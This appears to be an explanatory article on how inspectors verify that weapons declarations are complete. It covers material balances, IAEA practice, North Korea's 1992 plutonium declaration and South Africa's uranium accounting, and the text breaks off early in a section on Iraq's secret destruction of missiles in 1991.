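# Verifying the completeness of weapons dismantlement

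## What it means for a weapons declaration to be complete

Disarmament verification means checking that a state has kept its promise to give up a kind of weapon. It usually starts with a declaration, the state's formal statement of the weapons, materials and sites it has or once had. Inspectors, normally from an international body, visit the listed sites, count and measure what they find, and confirm the destruction of whatever the agreement bans. They also have to judge whether the state left anything off the list.

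Judging whether a declaration is complete was difficult in South Africa, which built nuclear weapons in secret and dismantled them before telling anyone; in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War; and in Syria, which joined the treaty banning chemical weapons in 2013. Scientists who monitor the atmosphere faced a similar problem with CFC-11, an ozone-destroying gas that some factories kept making after a global ban. Governments would face it again if they agreed to limit artificial intelligence (AI), because they would need a count of the specialised chips, the data centres that house them and the models developers train on them.

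### Correct and complete

Most of the vocabulary comes from nuclear inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons keep their nuclear material in peaceful use. In a report to its governing board, the IAEA (2013) described its task under its standard agreements as verifying both the correctness and completeness of states' declarations. A declaration is correct if the items on it are as described, for example if a store holds the forty canisters listed and each contains the stated amount. It is complete if it omits nothing that should have been declared, such as a forty-first canister kept elsewhere.

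The pairing of correctness and completeness dates from the early 1990s. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of conversations that PNNL, a US government laboratory, recorded with former inspectors, one inspector recalls working out the phrase in the office of Hans Blix, then director general of the IAEA. The group argued over whether correctness already implied completeness. They decided that a declaration was correct if the state had what it said it had, and that whether it also had anything undeclared was a separate matter.

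Inspectors can check whether a declaration is correct with scales, seals and radiation detectors, because the state shows them what to measure and where. A declaration is complete only if the state has nothing undeclared anywhere else. Finding one hidden canister would disprove this, but no single measurement can confirm it. Correctness and completeness coincide only when a state declares almost nothing, as about 120 states did under a simplified arrangement in 2003, because a state's claim to have none is correct only if it is also complete.

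For decades the IAEA mostly assumed that states' declarations were complete. Richard Hooper, who managed its reform programme in the 1990s, wrote for the agency (2003) that inspectors used to verify a state's first report and then move on, location by location, tacitly assuming that the report left nothing out. Iraq showed that this assumption was wrong. It had carried on much of its secret nuclear work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, its main nuclear research centre, as an IAEA account later acknowledged. In 1991 the agency's board told its director general, Hans Blix, to verify that South Africa's first report was complete, and such assessments, which are slow, then became routine. Robert Kelley, who took part in the nuclear weapons inspections in South Africa, Iraq and Libya, divides denuclearisation into three phases in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023). He expects checking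 correctness and completeness to take longer than either making the weapons safe or moving the nuclear material out of the country.

### The material balance

The basic tool is a material balance, which compares what a state made or acquired with what it used, destroyed or still holds. For example, a state might have made 100 chemical shells, fired 60 in a war, destroyed 30 and kept 8 in a store where inspectors can count them.

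100 − 60 − 30 − 8 = 2

Two shells are unaccounted for. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) gives the same calculation for any period: opening stock, plus increases, minus decreases, minus the stock physically present at the end.

If a state's records show two more shells produced than it can account for, the shells may never have existed. A clerk may have entered a small batch twice, or a factory manager may have inflated the output figure to meet a target. Alternatively, a crew may have dumped two leaking shells in a river without recording it, or an officer may be hiding them in a barn. The discrepancy is the same in every case, so "unaccounted for" means only that the evidence does not explain the difference. The problem gets much worse when a state destroys both weapons and paperwork with no inspectors present, as Iraq did.

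Shells can be counted exactly, so the gap between the records and the physical count should be zero, and any other result needs an explanation. For powders, liquids and gases, some gap is normal because every measurement has an error and some material sticks to pipes. The IAEA publishes the uncertainty it expects when a plant compares its records with its measured stock. The figure is 0.2 per cent for uranium enrichment, 1 per cent for a plant that extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, and 25 per cent for a separate waste store. At 1 per cent, a plant that handles 1,000 kilograms of plutonium in a year has a normal error of about 10 kilograms, which is more than the 8 kilograms the agency treats as roughly enough for one bomb.

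The glossary's examples of concealment include taking amounts of material small enough to fall within the expected gap, and falsifying records so that no gap appears. Falsifying records matters more for disarmament. If the state in the example admits to making only 98 shells, the balance comes to zero and the accounts show no trace of the two shells in the barn. The accounts would also miss the entire output of a secret factory, because it was never in the "made" column. A balance of zero is therefore reassuring only as far as inspectors have some independent reason to believe the production figure. A gap may come from poor but honest bookkeeping, and inspectors should expect one from a state with a long and messy weapons programme.

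### What inspectors compare with the declaration

Inspectors look for numbers that the state did not supply or could not easily have made up. Hooper describes how agency staff continuously compare each declaration with everything else the agency knows and ask the state to explain any inconsistency. For example, uranium mined and imported should match what the declared reactors and plants could have consumed, and research projects should make sense for the civil programme they supposedly serve. Analysts also list the plausible ways that particular state could get weapons material and check each one.

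Old operating records are often the best place to start, since years of daily entries by different people are tedious to forge. Inspectors in South Africa had outside agencies, including the FBI, date samples of the paper and ink. Dust wiped from a laboratory surface or liquid from a waste tank can also preserve traces of work that was never recorded or whose records were destroyed.

People can supply information that was never written down. Engineers can explain an odd figure in a ledger, and defectors can describe a programme that the state denies having, though they may exaggerate or know only part of it. The most prominent defector in the Iraqi case was Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's military industry, who left for Jordan in 1995. UNMOVIC, the United Nations inspection commission that worked on Iraq from 1999, reports in its retrospective *Observations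 and Lessons Learned* that after his defection inspectors questioned Iraqi information more sharply and expected Iraq to prove that nothing remained.

Foreign suppliers also keep records, which the inspected state does not control. An invoice for a special chemical or machine tool can reveal a production line missing from the declaration, or set an upper limit on how much that line could have made. Satellite images provide a dated record of construction that the state cannot edit afterwards.

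Inspectors can do little to check that a declaration is complete unless they can visit places the state never listed. The IAEA has long had the formal right to demand a "special inspection" of such a place, but Kelley writes that it gave up this right in practice by hardly ever using it over some fifty years. He counts two minor exceptions, Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993. The agency usually prefers an informal visit that lets both sides avoid a public confrontation. In 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement under which states report more of their nuclear industry and admit inspectors at short notice to any building on a nuclear site. Hooper noted that the agency came to no formal conclusion on completeness for states without this agreement.

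### North Korea, 1992

North Korea's first nuclear declaration, of 4 May 1992, shows what inspectors can and can't learn from samples. According to *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994), officials said they had separated about 100 grams of plutonium from a few damaged fuel rods in a single campaign in 1990. That is too little for even a crude bomb. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium, the waste, and the dust inside the sealed boxes where technicians had handled the plutonium, and sent them to laboratories in Europe and the United States.

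One test showed when the plutonium had been purified. Plutonium always contains some plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241. Chemical purification removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since shows how much time has passed. The dust pointed to separate purifications in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

A second test compared the proportions of plutonium isotopes, or variants, in the product and the waste. These proportions depend on how long the fuel stayed in the reactor, so they would have matched if both materials had come from the same rods. They didn't match. Blix told the UN Security Council, in a briefing published by the IAEA (1993), that the plutonium and the waste were "like two gloves which don't match". There should therefore be other waste that matches the plutonium and other plutonium that matches the waste.

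The analysis could not show whether the plutonium missing from the declaration amounted to grams or kilograms. Albright reports two scenarios that inspectors considered. In one, the extra material came from a small research reactor and amounted to a few tens of grams at most. In the other, North Korea had reprocessed more fuel from its larger reactor and had perhaps several kilograms. North Korea attributed the discrepancy to waste from a 1975 experiment mixing with the newer waste. Some American and IAEA officials thought that part of the discrepancy could have an innocent explanation, but that the measurements from the handling boxes could not.

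Satellite pictures then showed two apparent waste sites near the plant. Workers had covered one with earth and planted over it. The other was a building whose lower storey was hidden behind banked-up soil. Inspectors had already been inside that building and had seen only one floor. North Korea called both sites military and refused to let the agency take samples there, and in April 1993 the agency's board found it in breach of its agreement. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) concluded that inspectors could confirm neither the correctness nor the completeness of the declaration.

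A year later, inspectors lost a good chance to settle the matter. The reactor's fuel rods held a record of its history, but inspectors could use it only if they knew where in the core each rod had sat. North Korea unloaded the rods so hastily that any historical analysis became virtually impossible, according to Fischer (1997) in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General* (2002) still listed the 1992 declaration as unverified. The samples showed that something was wrong with the declaration, but quantifying the discrepancy would have required access and records that North Korea controlled.

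### How far finding nothing should reassure

More often, inspectors search and find nothing. How strongly that supports the declaration's completeness depends on how likely they were to find undeclared items if there were any.

Let p be the chance, before the search, that the state is hiding something, and d the chance that the search would have found it. Assume also that inspectors never raise a false alarm. They then come back empty-handed in two situations: the state is hiding something and they missed it, which has probability p(1 − d), or there was nothing to find, which has probability 1 − p. The chance of concealment that remains is the first as a share of both:

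p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Suppose 200 of 1,000 states are hiding weapons (p = 0.2). A thorough search that detects hidden weapons 90 per cent of the time (d = 0.9) catches 180 of these states and misses 20. It also finds nothing in the 800 honest states, so 20 of the 820 clean reports are wrong, or about 2 per cent. A weak search (d = 0.3) misses 140 of the 200, so 140 of the 940 clean reports are wrong. That is about 15 per cent, not much lower than the 20 per cent chance that a state was hiding weapons before any search.

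The conclusion also depends on how strongly a government suspected concealment before the search. A government that initially puts p at 0.8 should still see a 29 per cent chance of concealment after the thorough search. Two governments with different initial suspicions can therefore reason correctly from the same inspection report and disagree about what to do.

The probability d that a search will find a hidden item depends on inspectors' access, how well they know the programme and what they are looking for, so nobody can look it up for a real country. Blix told the Security Council in the IAEA briefing that a few kilograms of plutonium take up no more room than a fist, whereas separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. A search that would almost surely miss the metal might well find the waste tanks. Repeat visits help only when they could catch what earlier ones missed.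 Two independent searches with d = 0.3 each are equivalent to one with d = 0.51, but a second visit to the same empty warehouse adds almost nothing.

A state's refusal to give inspectors access is evidence that its declaration is incomplete, since a state with something to hide has more reason to refuse. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because states also refuse access to protect ordinary military secrets.

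Blix's UN inspection teams worked in Iraq from November 2002 until the eve of the American-led invasion in March 2003, and found no significant quantities of banned weapons. UN News' *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq’s weapons, Blix tells Security Council* (2003) reports that he said in June that banned items might still exist, but that a long list of unaccounted-for items does not justify concluding that they do. UNMOVIC later called proving the negative "a recipe for enduring difficulties and unending inspections".

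The IAEA's most favourable verdict on a state, the "broader conclusion", is that all nuclear material there remains in peaceful activities. It rests on finding no *indications* of anything undeclared, and the IAEA says that absolute assurance is not possible. In a 1997 report on Iraq, quoted at length by the Iraq Inquiry, a British investigation into the 2003 war, the agency wrote that some uncertainty is inevitable when inspectors try to prove the absence of things that are easy to hide. How much to accept was "a policy judgement", and a letter to the UN Security Council (1997) that December added that it was not a technical one. A 2 per cent chance that a few corroded shells remain in a barn is far less serious than a 2 per cent chance of a hidden nuclear weapon, and inspectors have no special authority to say which risks a government should accept.

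## South Africa: checking a destroyed arsenal against uranium records

South Africa is the only country known to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. By the end of 1989 it had six finished bombs and the uranium core of a seventh. They were gun-type weapons, the simplest design, in which a propellant fires one piece of uranium down a barrel into another to start the explosion. The design needs a lot of highly enriched uranium (HEU), which is uranium with at least 20 per cent of the isotope U-235. Natural uranium contains 0.7 per cent U-235, and the uranium in South Africa's bombs contained 80 to 90 per cent.

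South African technicians took the bombs apart in secret before any inspector came, so inspectors had no weapons to count but could still count uranium. If they could work out how much highly enriched uranium (HEU) the country had ever made, and then find all of it, none would be left for a hidden bomb. VERTIC (2021), a London organisation that studies verification, calls the inspectors' work the only practical attempt to verify how much bomb material an enrichment programme had made outside international inspection.

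### From dismantling to disclosure

President F. W. de Klerk took office in September 1989, after a ceasefire in the Angolan war and with apartheid close to collapse. On 26 February 1990 he ordered officials to dismantle the bombs so that South Africa could join the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Waldo Stumpf (1995), who headed the state's Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC) and chaired the dismantling committee, told a conference that dismantling of the first bomb began in July 1990. Technicians at Circle, the secret bomb factory of the state arms company Armscor, melted down the HEU, and drivers took it by night to the AEC's research centre at Pelindaba, near Pretoria. South Africa joined the treaty on 10 July 1991. The last load of HEU reached Pelindaba on the night of 5 to 6 September, and the country's inspection agreement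 with the IAEA took effect on 16 September.

On 30 October 1991 South Africa sent the IAEA its initial report, the declaration of nuclear material and facilities that the agreement requires. It listed hundreds of kilograms of HEU and did not mention bombs. Stumpf defends the omission by arguing that the treaty applies only from the day a state joins, and that the IAEA's instructions covered material and facilities, not projects that had already ended. According to a history of the programme by the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, the government also feared confrontational inspections like those then under way in Iraq. The government was ready to deny everything. At Circle, workers pulled down walls and broke up the concrete floor of the uranium workshop until radiation fell to the natural background level.

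The IAEA published its first assessment in September 1992, before South Africa had told it anything about the bombs. On 17 March 1993 de Klerk ordered the destruction of the programme's technical documents, which officials finished on 23 March. The next day he told Parliament that South Africa had built nuclear weapons and dismantled them, and he gave the IAEA access to the former programme's sites and remaining records. An IAEA team made three visits between April and August. Officials had an innocent reason to destroy the documents, because bomb drawings are dangerous to keep, but the first of Kelley's six lessons from South Africa, Iraq and Libya is that evidence should not be destroyed before a thorough analysis.

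### What the 1992 finding covered

In *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), the IAEA reported that its team had found "no evidence" that the list of facilities or the inventory of material was incomplete. Both findings concerned what existed on 30 September 1991, when the bombs were already gone and their HEU was in the inventory. The inspectors could therefore be right that the declaration included all the uranium without having an official account of what it had been for. Their findings did not cover past weapons work, bomb parts, drawings or the factory at Circle.

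The Institute for Science and International Security reports that inspectors suspected a weapons programme soon after they first arrived in South Africa, because the country had declared a large stock of weapon-grade uranium metal at Pelindaba. IAEA confidentiality rules kept them from saying so publicly.

In 1992 the team also visited Vastrap, an air force target range in the Kalahari Desert, which the IAEA had asked to see because of information it had received. Inspectors found a corrugated metal building about twenty metres wide with a concrete floor. Their hosts told them the air force used it as a store and workshop. Stumpf later explained that in 1987 technicians had put up a corrugated iron shed over one of two shafts drilled in the 1970s for a nuclear test. This was very probably the building the inspectors had entered. They took samples in and around it and found no evidence of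 a nuclear test. No test had taken place, because South Africa abandoned the site in 1977 after the Soviet Union and the United States noticed the preparations.

The other place was Building 5000, in an isolated part of the Pelindaba site. The AEC described it as an abandoned laboratory for general reactor experiments. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, scientists had used it in the late 1970s to bring the HEU for the first bomb briefly to the point of a chain reaction, which confirmed their calculations. South Africa had no duty to declare a disused building, and inspectors knew to ask about this one only because Western intelligence had told the IAEA about it.

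South Africa had let the team into every place it asked to see, but access alone was not enough to uncover the weapons programme. The inspectors also needed someone to tell them what the rooms had been for, or physical traces that only a weapons programme could explain. The programme had left few such traces at these two sites.

### What the enrichment plant's records could show

One pilot enrichment plant next to Pelindaba produced all of South Africa's HEU, with interruptions, from January 1978 to November 1989. An enrichment plant passes uranium gas through a long series of stages, each of which slightly raises the share of U-235. Natural uranium goes in, and a small stream of enriched product comes out at one end and a much larger stream of depleted uranium, called tails, at the other.

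The AEC first offered the plant's operating records. When the inspectors thought these insufficient, the AEC added its accounting records, electricity use figures, the history of uranium flows and imports, and its own yearly figures for material unaccounted for. Many of the records went back to the mid-1970s, although the standard agreement requires a state to keep them for only five years.

Each kind of record limits what the others could plausibly contain. South Africa's enrichment method takes a great deal of power, so the electricity figures limit how much separation the plant could have done. Stages separate nothing while out of service, so the logs of stage availability indicate how much of the plant was working in a given period. The feed and product registers list the uranium that went in and came out. To hide fifty kilograms of HEU, someone would have had to lower the entries in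 the product register and also falsify the stage logs and electricity figures for the same weeks to show idle stages and lower power demand.

The team checked records at random and examined periods when output rose or fell. For example, in August 1979 the uranium gas reacted violently with the hydrogen that carried it, and the plant withdrew no more HEU until July 1981. An outage that long should appear in every log. The records were consistent with one another and with the declared production over fifteen years. Inspectors also took their own measurements of many samples of the enriched and depleted uranium.

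However, the electricity figures began only in 1980. The plant made the HEU for the first bomb in 1978 and 1979, so the team had to rely on the other logs for that period.

The U-235 figures did not balance. AEC staff had measured enriched uranium carefully because it was valuable, but they had thought of the tails as waste of little value and had no formal system for checking their tails measurements. The inspectors set aside the AEC's own yearly figures for material unaccounted for, because plant managers had lacked instruments to measure uranium held up in the equipment and had been unwilling to stop production to drain it. The IAEA reported an "apparent discrepancy" at the pilot plant and another at a larger plant that made low-enriched uranium for power stations. It gave no figures for either, but thought that poor accounting might explain both.

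### How much the balance could hide

In *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, Cochran (1994) of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, worked out the size of the problem from outside. Cochran had a few numbers that the AEC had published and one that was not public.

Call the kilograms of natural uranium fed into the plant F, and the kilograms that came out as HEU, low-enriched uranium and tails H, E and T. The small letters f, h, e and t stand for the share of U-235 in each. The uranium that went in must equal the uranium that came out, and the same is true of the U-235:

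F = H + E + T

fF = hH + eE + tT

Putting the first equation into the second removes F, which leaves an expression for hH, the kilograms of U-235 in the HEU:

hH = [h / (h − f)] × [(f − t)T − (e − f)E]

Tails contain less U-235 than natural uranium, and the missing U-235 must have gone into the product. The AEC had published an average U-235 share of 0.00711 for the feed and 0.00456 for the tails, so each tonne of tails had lost about 2.55 kilograms of U-235. For HEU at 90 per cent, the first bracket is about 1.008 and barely changes the result.

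Cochran had learned from other sources that South Africa estimated its tails at 370,643 kilograms. If the plant had made only HEU, the U-235 in it would have been:

1.008 × 0.00255 × 370,643 ≈ 950 kg

Cochran then subtracted the tails that did not come from producing HEU available for weapons. About 37,000 kilograms came from two start-up periods, when the plant was filling with gas and discharged tails before it yielded any product. That figure was partly a guess and could be wrong by 16,000 kilograms. About 14,000 kilograms came from making fuel for the Safari-1 research reactor, and about 25,000 from making low-enriched uranium for the Koeberg power station. This left about 295,000 kilograms of tails, which corresponds to 758 kilograms of U-235 in HEU available for weapons.

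The estimate depends on the small difference between 0.00711 and 0.00456, and the second figure was poor. The tails sat in some 600 cylinders that operators had filled in layers, and over the years the share of U-235 had ranged from 0.2 to 0.6 per cent. The AEC gave the average an uncertainty of 0.00071, measured as one standard deviation. This is about 16 per cent of the tails figure but 28 per cent of the difference. The resulting error in the U-235 is:

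1.008 × 370,643 × 0.00071 ≈ 265 kg

Two standard deviations, which should include the true value about 95% of the time, come to roughly 530 kilograms. The AEC had announced 526. Cochran also worked backwards from 526 and got 367,000 kilograms of tails, close to the figure from his sources. This suggests that the tails measurement caused nearly all of the uncertainty.

A South African bomb held about 55 kilograms of HEU, which contained about 50 kilograms of U-235. The balance was therefore uncertain by about ten bombs' worth of material in either direction.

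The AEC had stated that the uncertainty was more than five times the "actual discrepancy", which puts the discrepancy below 105 kilograms of U-235. Cochran guessed that it was above 88 kilograms, since officials would otherwise have said the uncertainty was more than six times as large. South Africa seemed to have about 100 kilograms less U-235 in its HEU than the balance implied, and the AEC said the difference was in the tails. Cochran pointed out that this was unproved, and that a better measurement of the tails could just as easily increase the discrepancy as reduce it.

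A gap of 100 kilograms is well within the measurement error, so it was not evidence of concealment. But the balance would have looked much the same if South Africa had been hiding two bombs' worth. If measurement errors follow a bell curve and inspectors raise the alarm whenever the gap exceeds 526 kilograms, they would catch a state hiding 100 kilograms of U-235 about 5 per cent of the time. A state hiding 500 kilograms would have a slightly better than even chance of passing. Governments could therefore learn very little about completeness from the published balance alone.

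### How the IAEA narrowed the gap

Inspectors returned to South Africa four more times after the 1992 report. With AEC staff, they reviewed particular periods of operation, and the shutdowns between them, to see what had happened to the uranium in the plant. In *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), the IAEA reported that the resulting explanations had substantially reduced the discrepancy at the pilot plant. Given the normal uncertainties in such records, the agency considered it "reasonable to conclude" that the balance was consistent. It did not publish either the original or the reduced figure for the discrepancy. South African officials argued that revealing how much HEU they had would be unwise because it was all in one place.

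The team also made an estimate that depended much less on the tails. It used many thousands of operating records to reconstruct how much HEU the plant could have produced, and compared that with the amount South Africa had declared. It needed these records because outside estimates differ considerably. The Institute for Science and International Security assumed that the plant averaged about 10,000 separative work units (the standard measure of enrichment effort) a year, enough for some 60 kilograms of 90 per cent HEU, or 600 kilograms over about ten years of production. Cochran's method gives about 950 kilograms for the same plant. The difference of about 350 kilograms is enough for about six bombs.

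AEC technical reports described chemical losses, specific to the plant's gas mixture and construction materials, that had cut its output. Anyone who calculated production from the design alone would have overestimated the HEU and might have taken the difference for a hidden stock. The IAEA concluded that the plant could have produced about as much HEU as South Africa had declared. This conclusion is stronger evidence than the U-235 balance because it rests on records that would have been hard to falsify together. It is not fully independent, because almost all of those records came from the AEC.

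Work on the discrepancy at the plant for low-enriched uranium had lower priority and was still unfinished in September 1993.

Albright (2015) later gave more detailed figures in *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa*, putting total production at 993 kilograms of HEU containing 677 kilograms of U-235. Cochran had inferred that South Africa reported about 662 kilograms of U-235, give or take 49, and had counted another 36 for research reactor fuel separately. His total of 698 kilograms agrees with Albright's figure within his margin of error. Both estimates rely largely on South African data, however, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

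Cochran calculated that South Africa had enough HEU for about five more gun-type bombs, but suspected that the extra material was too weakly enriched for the bomb makers. Albright's breakdown supports this suspicion. According to Albright, the average enrichment of all the HEU was only 68 per cent, and much of it was material at around 42 per cent recovered from filters, powders and scrap. The weapons programme received just 478 kilograms, at an average of about 87 per cent.

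### Following the uranium through the bomb factory

In 1993 the inspectors could finally ask about the bombs. They compared the AEC's records of HEU sent to Armscor with Armscor's records of what it had received and returned. Albright's numbers give the resulting material balance. Of the 478 kilograms, about 88 ended up as scrap that the AEC recycled, processing lost about 6, and the seven cores held 385:

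478 − 88 − 6 − 385 = −1

The remaining kilogram is due to rounding. The balance could be this tight because staff at Circle weighed HEU to the nearest tenth of a gram when it left the vault in the morning and again when they returned it in the evening. The IAEA concluded that all the HEU supplied to the weapons programme had gone back to the AEC and was under inspection when the agreement took effect.

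This was stronger than anything the enrichment records could provide, but it covered only the HEU that the AEC had recorded sending to Armscor. Only checks at the enrichment plant could detect HEU that never appeared in the AEC's books.

On 22 September 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash of light over the South Atlantic, of the kind a nuclear explosion produces, and many people suspected a South African test. Stumpf replied that the first bomb did not receive its uranium until November 1979, and the IAEA's chronology dates its completion to the same month. By then the plant had made only about enough HEU for one bomb. The argument is sensible, but it relies on production records from a period for which there are no electricity figures.

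Inspectors then compared two sets of Armscor records: "build-history" log books for the finished weapons and experimental devices, and brief handwritten lists of the parts that technicians had removed from the deliverable bombs. They also checked the identification numbers on surviving components against both sets, and the records and numbers agreed. No lists of removed parts existed for the 1979 demonstration device or the early experimental models, so nobody could trace their non-nuclear parts in the same way.

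Only one IAEA employee, an American weapons engineer named Kelley who had a US security clearance, could study the bomb designs. The agency's staff come from many countries without nuclear weapons, and the treaty is meant to keep such knowledge from spreading. *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (Kelley, 2020) describes how Kelley conducted every interview in which design details came up, with help from a Russian specialist on the June visit. He then gave the director general a statement of his findings without the details. The IAEA's judgement that the weapons were consistent with the uranium accounts therefore relied heavily on one person whose reasoning it could not check.

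The team also asked South Africa to destroy any remaining parts, photographs and drawings that could reveal the bomb design, and to keep its archive for three months in case of further questions before destroying that too. Inspectors regarded a part as destroyed if nobody could measure its critical dimensions or recognise its function, or if repairing it would take longer or cost more than designing a new one. This rule was sensible for preventing another country from copying the bomb, but it meant that nobody could later repeat the comparison of log books and components.

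The IAEA and South Africa applied a similar test to the two shafts at Vastrap, agreeing to treat them as useless once restoring them would be harder or more expensive than drilling new ones. Armscor prepared a plan with suggestions from the IAEA, and workers began in June 1993. They filled the shafts with sand and cast plugs of reinforced concrete inside them at several depths. IAEA inspectors watched the final work between 26 and 30 July.

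### What depended on South Africa's consent

The IAEA had a legal right to inspect South Africa's uranium but no right to investigate the bombs. South Africa had not belonged to the treaty when it made them and had broken no agreement with the agency. Kelley therefore calls the work at the weapons sites "transparency visits" rather than inspections. The team could look and report but had no power to correct anything. South Africa let the team into every site it asked to see, including some with no known link to the programme, and invited it to return at any time.

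The first meetings were tense. Most of the team had spent almost two years in Iraq and expected lies and obstruction. The South Africans had watched the IAEA destroy buildings there and did not want the same treatment. Within a day or two both sides relaxed. The team also needed the AEC's help. In a 1995 account of the work, former IAEA officials von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos wrote that verifying such a large nuclear industry required extensive cooperation, because inspectors needed to enter closed plants and consult operating archives.

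This openness is itself evidence, since a government hiding a bomb would risk exposure by letting experienced inspectors choose where to go. The South African government also had reasons to be honest. It wanted to end the country's isolation, and it expected to lose power within a year or two to the African National Congress (ANC), which in late 1992 had accused it of hiding weapon-grade material. But because the access was voluntary, the government could also decide what to exclude, and it excluded two subjects.

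South Africa regarded the aircraft and missiles meant to carry the bombs as conventional military secrets and would not let the IAEA ask about them. American teams destroyed much of its missile capability under a separate arrangement between the two countries.

South Africa also refused to discuss foreign suppliers. It had bought equipment and materials in breach of an arms embargo, and naming the sellers could have led to prosecutions. The refusal had started in 1992, when the AEC withheld the shipping documents for uranium it had imported without safeguards. Inspectors therefore could not use suppliers' invoices as an independent check. This mattered because, for example, a plant fed with imported low-enriched uranium would need much less enrichment work to make each kilogram of HEU and could produce more than the logs suggested. The IAEA tested samples for signs of this and found none.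 Kelley judged the restrictions reasonable and thought they did not prevent a successful outcome.

They may have mattered more for other countries. Kelley reports that in 1993 Circle was pressing magnets of a size and strength suitable for centrifuges for enriching uranium. He thinks this work may have benefited the smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist who supplied centrifuge technology to Libya and Iran. Accounting for every kilogram of South Africa's HEU would not have prevented that.

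Inspectors could not properly check the natural and depleted uranium. Armscor had used both in experimental devices, but neither it nor the AEC had recorded how much went into the programme, because they regarded it as ordinary metal of little value. Inspectors confirmed that the amount returned matched the summary records, but they could not calculate a balance without knowing how much had been sent. The IAEA's statement that it had no indication of substantial amounts unaccounted for is therefore much weaker than its conclusion on HEU. However, depleted uranium is also much less dangerous, because it cannot be made into a bomb core.

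### Waste drums, lost files and the final verdict

South Africa's 1991 declaration turned out to be incomplete. Albright reports that the country said its pilot plant had produced about 921 kilograms of HEU, 72 kilograms less than the later total of 993. The added 72 kilograms, which contained about 30 kilograms of U-235, came from scrap, filters, powders and the cold traps that catch uranium gas, and from revised estimates. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of U-235 as roughly enough for a bomb, but this material was scattered through the leftovers of an industrial plant, and some of it was not worth recovering.

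For years, inspectors and AEC staff measured small quantities of HEU in thousands of waste drums at Pelindaba, adding further, relatively small amounts to the declared stock. Kelley writes that describing some of the waste took until 2012, by which time it was an accounting problem because nobody feared that the weapons programme would return. Each gram they found also made a hidden stock less likely, because it accounted for uranium that the balance implied existed. A demand for exact figures in 1991 would have forced the AEC to guess or miss its deadline.

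The IAEA completed its check of the initial report in 1995 and ended its special monitoring of the old weapons sites and equipment in 2004. It reached its "broader conclusion", that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful use, only in its statement for 2010. The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, by the former IAEA official Olli Heinonen, notes that South Africa then joined a group of 58 states that all had the standard inspection agreement and the Additional Protocol. South Africa had accepted the protocol in 2002.

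The conclusion also requires that inspectors find no sign of anyone diverting declared material. The IAEA repeats the assessment every year, so the conclusion describes the present and can lapse. It does not mean that the agency has reconstructed the production of every kilogram since 1978. The verdict came nineteen years after the initial report, partly because neither the protocol nor the broader conclusion existed when South Africa joined the treaty.

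Nobody can now retrace the work behind the 1993 assessment in detail. The IAEA had lost control of its findings in Iraq to the UN commission and the United States, and was determined to keep its South African findings to itself. The director general ordered the team to hand in all its records, and the agency shared the details with no member state, so no government held a copy. When Kelley and others looked for the notes and photographs in 2004, after several office moves and many retirements, they found almost nothing. Some files were found in 2008, but a clerk destroyed them the following year. Kelley's account relies heavily on memory, and for many technical details he was the only person on the team who saw the evidence.

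South Africa's chemical and biological weapons never underwent a comparable check. The military developed both during the 1980s under the name Project Coast, and South Africa ended the chemical programme before ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1995. It had joined the treaty banning biological weapons in 1975, so the biological work, unlike the nuclear bombs, broke an existing obligation. That treaty has no inspectorate. Much of what the public knows about Project Coast comes from hearings held in 1998 by the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which South Africa set up after apartheid to investigate the crimes of that era.

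## Iraq's missiles and nuclear programme: accounting after secret destruction

South Africa dismantled its bombs before any inspector arrived, but it kept the uranium and most of the ledgers. Iraq destroyed weapons while inspectors were already working in the country, hid this for about nine months, and then told them it had made no record of the destruction. Inspectors spent much of the next seven years working out what had ended up in desert pits, foundries and rivers.

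### What resolution 687 required

The UN Security Council adopted resolution 687 on 3 April 1991 as part of the formal ceasefire after the Gulf War. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, all ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and the plants that made them. It also had to agree not to acquire nuclear weapons or the material for them. The Council set up UNSCOM to deal with the missiles and the chemical and biological weapons, and made the IAEA responsible for the nuclear programme. Iraq could not resume normal oil exports until it had complied. According to the Washington Institute's *Dismantling Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1997), this restriction had cost Iraq more than $100 billion by February 1997.

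UNSCOM's *Letter Dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives* (1999), a detailed account of its disarmament work, describes a three-step system. Iraq would disclose everything it had, inspectors would verify the disclosure, and Iraq would then destroy or surrender the banned items under international supervision. Iraq's missile declaration was due within fifteen days. UNSCOM thought it could have finished the missile work fairly quickly if Iraq had cooperated fully.

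Inspectors could go to any site, declared or not, at any time and without notice, and see any document or person they judged relevant. Iraq had no legal right to refuse, whereas South Africa admitted inspectors to its weapons sites by choice. When Iraq's first declarations proved inadequate, the Council demanded "full, final and complete disclosure" in August 1991, and in October it approved plans for long-term monitoring. For two years, Iraq refused to acknowledge the monitoring plans.

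Iraq limited how inspectors could use these rights. Iraqi officials tracked the teams closely enough to predict when and where many visits would take place, and guards blocked other visits at security and presidential sites. UNSCOM conceded that most of its monitoring inspections had been at sites Iraq had declared.

### The secret destruction of 1991

Soon after the resolution passed, a committee of senior officials that included Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, decided to hand over only some of the weapons, mostly the least modern. Iraq still had 133 imported long-range missiles. It gave 48 to UNSCOM for destruction and kept the other 85.

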